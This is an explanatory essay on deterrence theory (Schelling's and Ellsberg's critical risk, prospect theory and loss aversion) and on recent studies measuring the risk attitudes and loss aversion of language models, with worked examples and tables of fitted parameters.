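# Risk preferences and loss aversion of language models, and what they mean for deterrence

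## How a threat depends on the target's attitude to risk

Deterrence is the use of a threat to prevent an action. The threatener warns the target that punishment will follow if the target takes a particular action, and the threat succeeds when the target holds back. Compellence uses a threat to force an action, as when the threatener demands that the target withdraw its troops and threatens punishment for refusal.

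In either case, the target rarely knows for certain that it would be punished. The threatener may be bluffing or may decide not to follow through. A target that acts is therefore taking a gamble, since it may keep what it has seized or be punished. Whether it takes the gamble depends on the size of the prize, the size and likelihood of the punishment, and how it weighs these against each other. Researchers have recently begun to measure how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make this trade-off.

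### The gamble in numbers

Suppose the target gets 0 if it does not act. If it acts, it gains 10 when it is not punished and loses 90 when it is. The units could be millions of dollars or points in a game.

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome multiplied by its probability. When the chance of punishment is 5%, acting has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which beats the 0 from refraining. When the chance is 20%, the same sum gives −10. Somewhere in between, the two options tie. With G for the gain, L for the loss and p for the probability of punishment, acting is worth (1 − p)G − pL. Setting this equal to 0 and solving for p gives

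p* = G / (G + L)

which is 10 / 100, or 10%. This is the target's critical risk, the probability of punishment above which it prefers to refrain. The threatener does not have to make punishment certain. It has to make the target believe that the chance is better than one in ten. A more tempting prize raises the bar (with a gain of 30 the critical risk is 25%), and a heavier punishment lowers it (with a loss of 990 it is 1%).

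The 10% figure applies to a target that chooses by expected value alone. Such a target has no preference between a sure 50 and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Most people would take the sure 50. Preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value is called risk aversion, and the opposite preference is called risk seeking.

Economists usually account for risk aversion through utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. If the first 50 is worth 60 units of utility and the second 50 only 40 more, the sure 50 brings 60 units and the coin toss an average of 50. Ellsberg (1960) explained in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* that analysts pick these numbers so that maximizing average utility reproduces the person's actual choices among gambles. The numbers therefore reflect the person's attitude to risk as well as their order of preference. The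 formula for p* still holds when G and L are utilities, but a risk-averse target and a risk-neutral one then have different values of G and L. The example here uses plain payoffs, so that a target's attitude to risk shows up as a departure from 10%.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the best-known description of how people's choices depart from expected value. Its central observation, according to Payne (2025) in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, is that people who feel they are losing relative to some mental anchor make riskier choices than people who feel ahead, even when every option has the same expected value. The theory has four parts.

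A decision-maker counts outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. This is often the status quo, but a government that lost a province last year may still judge outcomes against the old border, in which case holding back also counts as a loss. Because the reference point can change while the outcomes stay the same, describing the same options as gains or as losses can change which one the decision-maker chooses. This is called a framing effect, and it can also change whether a threat works.

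Outcomes then pass through a value curve, which flattens as they move away from the reference point: the step from 0 to 10 feels larger than the step from 100 to 110. The 1992 version gives the curve a formula, with x for the gain or loss:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

On this curve, a sure gain of 50 has a value of 31.3 and an even chance of gaining 100 has an average value of 28.8, so the person takes the sure gain. With losses, the person gambles instead, because a sure loss of 50 has a value of −70.4 and an even chance of losing 100 has an average value of −64.7.

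The 2.25 in the second line is loss aversion, usually written λ (lambda). A loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. With the 1992 figures, a coin toss with a possible loss of 10 must offer a gain of about 25 to be acceptable. For a target that regards punishment as a loss, a higher λ lowers the critical risk.

The last part is probability weighting, the treatment of a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is. A person multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight w(p) in place of the probability p itself:

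w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ (gamma) equals 1, the weight is the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which means people give rare outcomes too much weight and likely ones too little. For example, a 10% chance of a loss counts as about 17%, and a 90% chance of a gain as about 71%.

These estimates are medians from 25 graduate students who chose among hypothetical gambles for money. They are the usual benchmark for comparing language models with people, but they describe laboratory choices rather than decisions about whether to risk a war.

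### Threatening a risk

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 (Schelling (1980) is a later edition), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why even threateners who could make punishment certain often threaten less than the largest punishment available. He observed that a promise burdens the person who makes it when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. If threats never failed, an oversized one would merely be unnecessary. But the threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, or the message may not get through, and then the threatener must either carry out a punishment that hurts both sides or back down.

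In Schelling's model, the target's gain is 1 and its loss is X, and a threat can work only if the chance of punishment is above 1/(1 + X). With a loss nine times the gain, as in the base example, that threshold is again 10%. Schelling then considered the threatener's payoff, letting P be the probability that the threat fails for some reason unrelated to its size. Suppose P is 20%, the target's compliance is worth 10 to the threatener, and the threatener loses 90 by carrying out the punishment. Threatening certain punishment has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening an 11% chance of the same punishment deters the same target and has an expected value of about 6. Any chance between 10% and roughly 44% is better for the threatener than making no threat, and the best choice is just above 10%. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who applied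 the theory to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, also give the risk of error as a reason to keep threats small, since a threat that always works has no obvious upper limit.

The lower limit of that range is the target's critical risk, so the threatener cannot choose well without knowing it. If this target were so risk-seeking that it would refrain only when the risk exceeded 50%, no threat would be worth making, because the threatener can accept a risk of at most 44%.

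Schelling conceded that the model makes the special assumption that failure does not depend on the size of the threat. In his example, some burglars steal for money and will certainly be deterred by the right odds of arrest, while others steal for fun and will not be deterred by any odds. If preferences varied smoothly across the population, each increase in the chance of punishment would deter a few more people. The case for the smallest workable threat would then be weaker, and it would matter more to know how critical risks vary across targets.

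A second reason to threaten a risk rather than a certainty is that the threat is easier to believe. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, noted that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would harm the threatener or even be irrational. The problem is extreme between two countries with large nuclear arsenals, because a leader who says "stop, or I will destroy us both" is hard to believe. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance," in which the threatener starts or continues something dangerous and doesn't fully control the final decision. A limited war, for example, might grow through a false alarm or an officer's panic, whether or not either government wants it to. He compared the Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of detonation rising as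 the enemy crosses more of them. To raise the risk, a threatener has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. It can't merely announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today.

One of Schelling's examples of such a threat is a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. A 5% chance of punishment would not deter the expected-value target in the base example, whose critical risk is 10%. The same threat would deter a more cautious target that refrains when the risk is over 4%.

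### When holding back is the gamble

The phrase "critical risk" comes from Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked closely with the military. In his 1960 paper, the Soviet leadership chooses between launching a surprise nuclear attack and waiting, without knowing whether the United States will strike first if it waits. The critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which the Soviets would consider the two options equally good. They wait if their estimate of the probability is below this threshold and attack if it is above. In the base example, by contrast, the target refrains when the probability is above the 10% threshold.

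If A is the value of no war, B the value of striking first and C the value of suffering the first strike, the critical risk is (A − B)/(A − C), the probability of being attacked at which striking first and waiting are equally good. Suppose the Soviets value no war at 0 and being struck first at −100. If a surprise attack would still bring heavy retaliation, so that striking first is worth −80, they would do better to strike first only if they thought an American attack was more than 80% likely. If a surprise attack would destroy most American missiles, striking first might be worth −20, and the critical risk falls to 20%. Ellsberg concluded that it was better to base weapons where they could survive an attack than to station vulnerable missiles in Europe, because vulnerable missiles could lower the Soviets' critical risk and also give them more reason to expect a strike.

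Whether a cautious target is easy to deter depends on which option it regards as safe. In the base example, acting is the gamble and refraining is safe, so risk aversion favors the threatener. In Ellsberg's model, waiting is the gamble and attacking has a single known, terrible value, so a leader who prefers certainty has more reason to attack.

Ellsberg also wanted waiting to look better than attacking by a wide margin, because American estimates could be wrong, payoffs could shift, and Soviet behavior could be impulsive or unauthorized. In the base example, a 12% risk of punishment is over the threshold but makes acting only 2 points worse than refraining. A 30% risk makes it 20 points worse, which leaves far more room for error. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, a later study, reformulated critical risk within a game where the sides bargain step by step without full information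 about each other.

### Two things in "fear of catastrophe"

The "fear of catastrophe" that people often say deters combines how bad the outcome would be for the target with how the target treats uncertainty about it. The standard theory of brinkmanship tends to treat the second as a result of the first. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022/23), describe the theory as holding that whoever cares more about the stakes will tolerate more risk of disaster. They object that this leaves out the decision-makers, who differ in risk tolerance and emotional self-control and may react differently to the same situation.

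Two imaginary targets show why the distinction matters. Each gains 10 if it acts and goes unpunished. The first counts full punishment as a loss of 190 and takes probabilities at face value, so its critical risk is 10/200, or 5%. The second counts full punishment as a loss of 90 but treats every small probability as double what it is, so its critical risk is also 5%. A 6% chance of full punishment deters both, and an observer who watched only that threat could not tell them apart. Now suppose the threatener instead promises certain punishment at 6% of full scale. Full punishment would take the first target from 10 to −190, a drop of 200, so the reduced version is a drop of 12, which outweighs the gain of 10 and still deters it. For the second target the full drop is 100 and the reduced drop is only 6, so it acts and ends up 4 ahead.

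In Schelling's model, a risk of the full punishment is equivalent to a proportionate fraction of it imposed for certain. He remarked that the same number could be read as either the probability or the fraction. This holds for a target that chooses by expected value. If the target distorts probabilities, a threatener who replaces the risk with the certain fraction may lose the deterrent effect.

In real crises, nobody states the odds. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when probabilities are unclear, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. A target that puts the danger at 8% might then act as though it were 12% and be deterred. Schelling's threats depend on unclear odds like these, so an experiment that states the probabilities captures only part of their effect.

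### Why language models

Military organizations are trying out language models in settings where people make these judgments. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that defense ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring how AI might support human decisions in a crisis, with uses from intelligence analysis to contingency planning. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) likewise reports that militaries are increasingly experimenting with AI-assisted analysis and wargaming. No state is known to have given a language model authority over the use of nuclear weapons.

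A model can affect a threat without any such authority. If it advises the target, its advice will reflect whether it treats a 5% risk as tolerable. If it plays the adversary in a wargame, the players may conclude that real adversaries give way at the same point as the model. A model might also act directly for a target in a lesser dispute. In all these roles, "risk aversion" and "loss aversion" describe a pattern in the model's choices and do not imply that it feels fear.

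The experiments test both conversational models, trained mainly to answer directly, and reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers also have to check a model's decisiveness, meaning how reliably it gives the same answer when offered the same choice repeatedly. A critical risk of 10% is useful only if the target consistently refrains when the risk is 15%.

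## Expected value and the preference for certainty

The 10% critical risk in the base example assumes a target that chooses by expected value and gives the same answer every time. Researchers test how closely a language model fits this assumption by offering it gambles for imaginary money and recording which ones it takes.

### How researchers measure a model's attitude to risk

In the simplest test, the model chooses between two lotteries. Option A pays 5,000 with probability 80%, and option B pays 3,500 for certain. Option A has an expected value of 4,000, so a model that picks B gives up 500 on average in exchange for certainty. This choice shows that the model values A at less than 3,500, but not how much less.

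A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser considers as good as the gamble. A certainty equivalent below the expected value indicates risk aversion, and one above it indicates risk seeking. An experimenter can ask a model for this amount, but the answer may not match the model's choices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) compared stated amounts with choices in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google. They asked it for the certainty equivalents of many gambles over $0, $50 and $100. They also had it choose between two such gambles 3,000 times. After each choice, they kept the gamble it chose and replaced the other with a random new one. The choices revealed much finer differences in the model's preferences than the stated amounts did.

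An experimenter can estimate a model's certainty equivalent by offering the same gamble against a list of sure amounts and noting where the model switches between the gamble and the sure amount. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a short list, with sure amounts worth 100%, 80% and 50% of a lottery's expected value. The lottery pays 10 units in one of two currencies of equal worth, and the paper tests whether a model will accept fewer units to be certain of the currency that people supposedly prefer. A model might also take a sure 5 units out of caution alone, so the list includes a sure 5 in the other currency as a check.

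A language model calculates a score for each possible next word and then usually picks one partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. With all these methods, researchers therefore ask each question many times and record how often the model chooses the gamble. They also swap the two options, because many models tend to choose the option in a particular position. With open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can read the scores directly instead of sampling many answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026) do this with the scores for "A" and "B" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*.

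### A small fit by hand

To turn shares into a measure of risk attitude, researchers fit a formula to them. Suppose a model has to choose between an even chance of 100 and a sure amount. (The counts here are invented.) When the sure amount is 40, the model takes the gamble in 15 of 20 trials. When it is 50, the model takes the gamble in 5 of 20. A common choice rule, the logistic, is

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(C − S)))

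where S is the sure amount, C is the certainty equivalent and β (beta) is decisiveness. When β is 0 the model picks at random, and when β is very large it always takes the option it values more.

Under this rule, the natural logarithm of the odds of gambling equals β(C − S). The odds are 3 to 1 at a sure 40 and 1 to 3 at a sure 50, and their logarithms are 1.10 and −1.10. This gives two equations:

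β(C − 40) = 1.10

β(C − 50) = −1.10

Subtracting the second from the first gives 10β = 2.20, so β is 0.22 and C is 45. The model gives up 5 in expected value for certainty. If it values an amount x at x^σ, then 0.5 × 100^σ = 45^σ, which makes σ (sigma) about 0.87. A σ of 1 would mean it follows expected value. By the same formula, the model should take the gamble about 96% of the time when the sure amount is 30, which can be checked against new data.

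Now suppose the model had taken the gamble in all 20 trials at 40 and in none at 50. It would be decisive, but its certainty equivalent could lie anywhere between 40 and 50, so σ could be anything from 0.76 to 1. Any large enough β would fit. Experimenters therefore need closely spaced questions to learn much about a decisive model's attitude to risk.

### Reasoning models follow expected value more closely

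Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher expected value. Seven of the models were commercial, seven were open-weight, and six were intermediate training versions from one open family, Olmo 3, so the 20 are not 20 independent cases. The experiment used three pairs of lotteries:

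| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 33% | 96 with probability 34% | 33 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 80% | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with probability 10% | 4 with probability 20% | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair appeared once with amounts to win and once with the same amounts to lose. The researchers also varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. Some questions stated the probabilities, and others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. This made 324 questions per model, and the researchers asked each one 10 times.

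For every version of a question, the researchers calculated how often each chooser picked a given option, then correlated these shares between each pair of choosers. The commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value chooser. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. People had a correlation of only 0.14 with the expected-value chooser, probably because the lotteries resemble classic ones that lead people to depart from expected value. The conversational models were also poor substitutes for people. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched them most closely, with a correlation of just 0.42.

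The split between reasoning and conversational models persisted when Ge and colleagues tested eight models with three different prompt openings. The average correlation was 0.91 between pairs of reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one.

The conversational models' answers also depended heavily on the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and the kind of explanation requested. These factors affected reasoning models much less. People were closer to the reasoning models in this respect, since order and gain/loss wording had little effect on them.

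A model can be perfectly decisive without this steadiness. If it always picks the option listed first, swapping the options reverses its choice every time. If such a model advised a government under threat, its advice could depend on whether staff had listed "act" or "refrain" first.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that shift. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from expected value with either kind of explanation, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. Ge and colleagues suggest that a conversational model asked for mathematics may write more without reasoning better.

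Training for mathematical reasoning seems to separate the two groups. This is easier to see in the open-weight models, some of which come in two versions. With stated probabilities, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was close to random on losses, while its mathematical version chose decisively on both gains and losses. The ordinary and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B differed in the same way. The evidence from Olmo 3 is harder to interpret. Its developers trained the conversational 7B version from an early "thinking" version, and it became less decisive in the process. Later training stages made no systematic difference. Ge and colleagues therefore hypothesize that decisiveness depends on the early stage in which a model learns from example answers.

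### Odds learned from a record

The description-history ("DH") gap in the paper's title is the difference between choices made from stated probabilities and choices made from a list of past payoffs. Every commercial model moved away from expected value when given only a history. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Nearly all the open-weight reasoning models also changed a great deal, so mathematical training does not reliably prevent this shift. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when given histories.

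The lists were probably not too long for the models, since even 100 payoffs take up a small part of the text they can handle, and many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. A short list also gives any reader an unreliable estimate of the odds, because an outcome with a 10% probability fails to appear in 20 draws about 12% of the time.

A government that judges a threat by how often the threatener has followed through is learning the odds from a record. GPT-5.1 might respond to a record of 2 punishments in 20 disputes much as it would to a stated 10% chance of punishment, but a conversational model could decide differently depending on which it was given.

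### What three pairs of lotteries can show

To describe the choices more precisely, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with four parameters: the curvature of the value function (σ), probability weighting (γ), and separate measures of decisiveness for gains and losses. They allowed each parameter to range from 0.01 to 1,000.

| Chooser | σ, stated odds | γ, stated odds | β for gains / losses, stated odds | β for gains / losses, histories |
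|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 / 802 | 460 / 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 / 711 | 1,000 / 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 / 244 | 4.81 / 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 / 42 | 2.61 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 |
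| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 / 0.01 | 7 / 7 |

When the odds are stated, σ and γ are similar for almost all the choosers, who differ mainly in decisiveness. The decisiveness of 0.01 for people facing losses means that the group's answers looked almost like coin tosses. Each person wasn't necessarily undecided, because the researchers pooled different people's answers.

Loss aversion, λ, is missing from the table for a mathematical reason. Suppose both options can only lose money. Option A loses a with probability p, and option B loses b with probability q. In standard prospect theory, each option's value is λ times a negative number, so the logarithm of the odds of choosing A is

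β × λ × [w(q)b^σ − w(p)a^σ]

Only the product βλ affects the choice, so a model with λ = 2 and β = 5 would give the same answers as one with λ = 1 and β = 10. But the two would respond differently to a threat. In the base example, with no other distortion, doubling the weight of the loss (λ) lowers the critical risk from 10% to 10/(10 + 180), or 5.3%, while doubling decisiveness (β) leaves it unchanged.

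Questions about gains alone can reveal β, but using that value to work out λ requires assuming that β is the same for losses. Separating β from λ without that assumption requires gambles that combine a possible gain with a possible loss, and none of the three pairs includes such a gamble.

Ge and colleagues also fitted the standard version, and the results show that the problem is serious. With stated odds, λ was 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the two models made similar choices. Taken literally, a λ of 1,000 would mean that a one-in-9,000 chance of punishment was enough to deter GPT-5.1. The estimate of σ for people fell from 0.87 to 0.04, even though the errors of the two fits were about the same size.

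Even σ remains uncertain, because the three pairs are too far apart to estimate it precisely. A model that takes probabilities at face value matches the expected-value chooser in pair 1 only if (100/96)^σ exceeds 34/33, which requires a σ above 0.73. It matches in pair 3 only if (7/4)^σ is less than 2, which requires a σ below 1.24. Pair 2 doesn't narrow this range, so any σ between 0.73 and 1.24 gives a perfect score.

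This range of σ affects how well a threat deters. When gains and losses have the same curvature and λ is 1, the critical risk in the base example is 1/(1 + 9^σ), which is about 17% for a σ of 0.73 and about 6% for a σ of 1.24. A σ below 1 means risk aversion when only gains are at stake, but it also weakens the threat of punishment. It flattens the curve for losses, so a loss of 90 counts as less than nine times a gain of 10.

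A change in one fitted parameter can also offset a change in another. GPT-5.1 has a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81 in the main version, but 1.33 and 1.16 in the standard one. (The main version's 95% interval for σ runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes its estimate of 0.87.) If λ is 1, the two values of σ alone would imply critical risks of 13% and 5%. Including γ changes these to 8.6% and 7.5%. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as precise estimates. Their finding that reasoning and conversational models choose differently is more reliable because it is based on the choices themselves.

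### Breaking ties and paying for certainty

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models followed the basic rules of consistent choice more often when they reasoned before answering. They then varied the prize, the probability and the sure amount for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. With reasoning switched on, the model switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. Its fitted σ was about 1, and it weighted probabilities close to their stated values. For this one small model, the results from these more varied gambles narrow the range that the three pairs left open.

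In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models, several of them newer than GPT-5.1, choices between a coin toss and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. They ran 30 simulated participants per model, each making 90 choices. In the gain-only and loss-only questions, they set about half the sure amounts within 20% of the gamble's expected value. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 followed expected value closely. Each took the gamble at least 94.3% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, at 83.5% and 10.8%, and GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time even when it had the lower expected value.

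When the two expected values were equal, most of the models preferred the sure amount and took the gamble in only 10.8% to 38.1% of cases. A preference for certainty that appears only in ties falls short of true risk aversion, which means accepting a lower expected value to avoid uncertainty.

Slight risk aversion and a tie-break toward certainty can look alike when the sure amounts are far apart. For a model with a σ of 0.9, a coin toss for £10 has a certainty equivalent of £4.63, so the model gambles when the alternative is £4 and takes the sure amount when the alternative is £5. A model that follows expected value and breaks ties toward certainty would make the same choices. Some of Marks and Vollberg's comparisons were closer than this, so their results rule out strong risk aversion in models like GPT-5.2, but not slight risk aversion.

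In the base example, a target that only breaks ties toward certainty still has a critical risk of 10%. It refrains when the chance of punishment is exactly 10%, but at 9.9% acting is worth 0.1 more than refraining, so it acts. A threatener can deter a target with a concave utility curve, one that bends downward across gains and losses alike, with a lower chance of punishment, because each additional unit of loss reduces that target's utility by more than the one before.

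Buchanan and Foster found this stronger kind of risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the models reasoned before answering. Each had to choose between two investment portfolios with a single letter, knowing only their average return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The researchers assumed that a portfolio's value is

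V = m − k(m² + s²)

where m is the average return, s is the standard deviation and k measures risk aversion. They estimated k from the ratio of a model's sensitivity to risk and its sensitivity to return. An indecisive model responds weakly to both, so the ratio separates caution from randomness. They also showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position.

The estimates of k ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 0.005. At that value, a model would accept a much lower average return in exchange for less risk. It would rate a portfolio that returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30 no higher than one that returns 5.7% with a standard deviation of 10.

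If we read the payoffs in the base example as percentage returns, the same formula gives a payoff x a utility of x − kx². With k = 0.005, the gain of 10 has a utility of 9.5 and the loss of 90 has a utility of −130.5, so the critical risk is 9.5/140, or 6.8%.

| Target | Critical risk | Response to an 8% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with ties broken toward certainty | 10% | Acts |
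| k = 0.0031 (Qwen 3, 8B) | 7.8% | Refrains |
| k = 0.005 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 6.8% | Refrains |
| k = 0.0114 (Ministral 3, 8B) | 4.6% | Refrains |

These figures come from applying the formula beyond the portfolios in the experiment, which all had positive average returns and some risk. They illustrate the size of the effect and are not predictions of how the models would respond to an actual threat.

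The same curve works against the threatener when holding back is the gamble. In Ellsberg's model of surprise attack, values of −20 for striking first and −100 for being struck first give a critical risk of 20%. With a k of 0.005, those values become −22 and −150, and the critical risk falls to 14.7%, so less suspicion is enough to trigger an attack.

Buchanan and Foster's results don't necessarily conflict with those for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. The models they tested answered without deliberating, and a question about an annual portfolio may evoke the cautious advice common in writing about investment. Their estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also among the less certain, since the formula fit its choices worse than any other model's. When the two portfolios were identical, Sonnet almost always chose the one in the same position.

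A model's risk preferences can depend heavily on the task. GPT-4o mini was consistently risk-averse with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, but it often took losing bets in Marks and Vollberg's coin tosses. A threatener who had seen only the portfolio results would have expected this model to be easy to deter.

A model may also prefer known odds to unknown ones. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. With reasoning switched on, the model strongly preferred the known bet. Ellsberg described a similar dislike of unclear probabilities in people, and the result suggests that a vague threat might deter such a model better than a precise one. But the two bets had the same expected value, so the preference could be another way of breaking ties, and the experiment doesn't show how much the model would give up to know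 the odds.

### Stakes without a price

The possible outcomes of a crisis may include a lost province or a war, which have no stated values, so an analyst who wants to calculate a model's critical risk has to work out how much each outcome is worth to the model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer a way to do this in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which outcome each model would prefer.

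They represented each outcome's utility as a bell curve, with an average m and a spread s, to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((m_x − m_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

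The formula for critical risk, G/(G + L), relies on what Mazeika and colleagues call the expected utility property: the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A model can rank outcomes coherently without having this property. Suppose the fitted utilities are 0 for refraining, 10 for seizing the province and −90 for punishment. A gamble with a 90% chance of the province and a 10% chance of punishment should then have a utility of 0, the same as refraining. If the model's comparisons of this gamble with other outcomes give it a utility of −20 instead, the formula will give the wrong critical risk for that model.

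A model can satisfy this property without following expected value in money. For example, the target with a k of 0.005 satisfies it perfectly, but its critical risk is 6.8% rather than 10%.

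## The weight given to losses

A target can take every probability at face value and still refrain when the risk is below 10%. It only has to give a loss of 90 more than nine times the weight of a gain of 10. Prospect theory attributes this to loss aversion (λ). If the value curve is otherwise a straight line, acting is worth (1 − p)G − pλL, and setting this equal to 0 gives

p* = G / (G + λL)

In the base example, the critical risk is 10% when λ is 1, about 6.9% when λ is 1.5, and 4.7% when λ is 2.25, the classic human estimate. A threatener who assumed that a language model weighs losses as people do might therefore threaten a 5% chance of punishment, which would not deter a model with a λ of 1.

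### Estimating λ from accepted and refused bets

Choices among losses alone can't separate λ, the weight given to losses, from decisiveness, as the fits by Ge and colleagues showed. Experimenters therefore use mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss. Usually the model is offered a coin toss that wins G or loses L, and it can accept or refuse. If the value curve is straight, the model accepts when G is greater than λL, so λ is the ratio of gain to loss at which it switches from refusing to accepting.

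*Mimicry without understanding* uses a series of coin tosses in which a win always pays $6 and the possible loss rises from $2 to $7. Suppose a model accepts the tosses with losses of up to $4 and refuses the rest. Its break-even loss is between $4 and $5, so its λ is between 6/5 and 6/4. The paper averages the two ratios, which gives (1.2 + 1.5)/2 = 1.35.

This method gives a slightly misleading score to a model with no loss aversion. Such a model accepts a possible loss of $5 but is indifferent at $6, where the toss has an expected value of zero. If it refuses at $6, its score is (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.1. If it accepts at $6 and refuses at $7, its score is 0.93.

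Tak and colleagues instead varied both amounts and fitted a logistic curve to the answers. In their formula, the logarithm of the odds of accepting is

b + gG − hL

and λ is h/g. If an extra dollar of gain raises the log odds by 0.5 and an extra dollar of loss lowers them by 0.6, λ is 1.2. The constant b captures a general readiness or reluctance to gamble. A general reluctance stays the same when the punishment gets heavier, whereas the effect of λ grows with the punishment. Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, showed little sign of loss aversion in this test, although inducing fear changed its answers.

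λ equals the break-even ratio of gain to loss when the value curve is straight, but not when it bends. With the same exponent α for gains and losses, a coin toss between gaining G and losing L breaks even when G/L = λ^(1/α). If λ is 1.2, the break-even ratio is 1.2 on a straight line but 1.44 when α is 0.5. If the exponents for gains and losses differ, the ratio also changes with the size of the stakes. Comparing λ across studies can therefore mislead, and comparing the smallest gain at which each model accepts a toss with a given loss is safer.

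### Nine models and a coin toss

Marks and Vollberg provide the broadest set of estimates. Besides the gain-only and loss-only questions, each simulated participant answered 30 mixed ones, choosing between a coin toss and a guaranteed £0. The researchers drew the possible loss from a list of 20 amounts. To set the gain, they multiplied the loss by a random number between 0.5 and 3 and took the nearest amount on the list.

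Five formulas were fitted to each model's choices: expected value, expected utility, two versions of prospect theory, and a formula based on the model's own ratings of how each outcome would feel. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models. The λ estimates, which come from the mixed gambles, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

| Model | λ | Gain that balances a £5 loss | Fit of prospect theory (R²) | Gambles taken at equal expected value |
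|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.68 | −0.13 | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.46 | 0.46 | 31.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 | 0.66 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.33 | 0.73 | 27.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.52 | 0.65 | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.63 | 0.71 | 26.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.13 | 0.81 | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.56 | 0.25 | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.48 | 0.21 | 56.6% |

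The balancing gains are calculated from the fitted curves. R² measures how well the fuller version of prospect theory fits all of a model's choices, including the gain-only and loss-only ones. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means the theory does no better than predicting the model's overall rate of gambling for every question.

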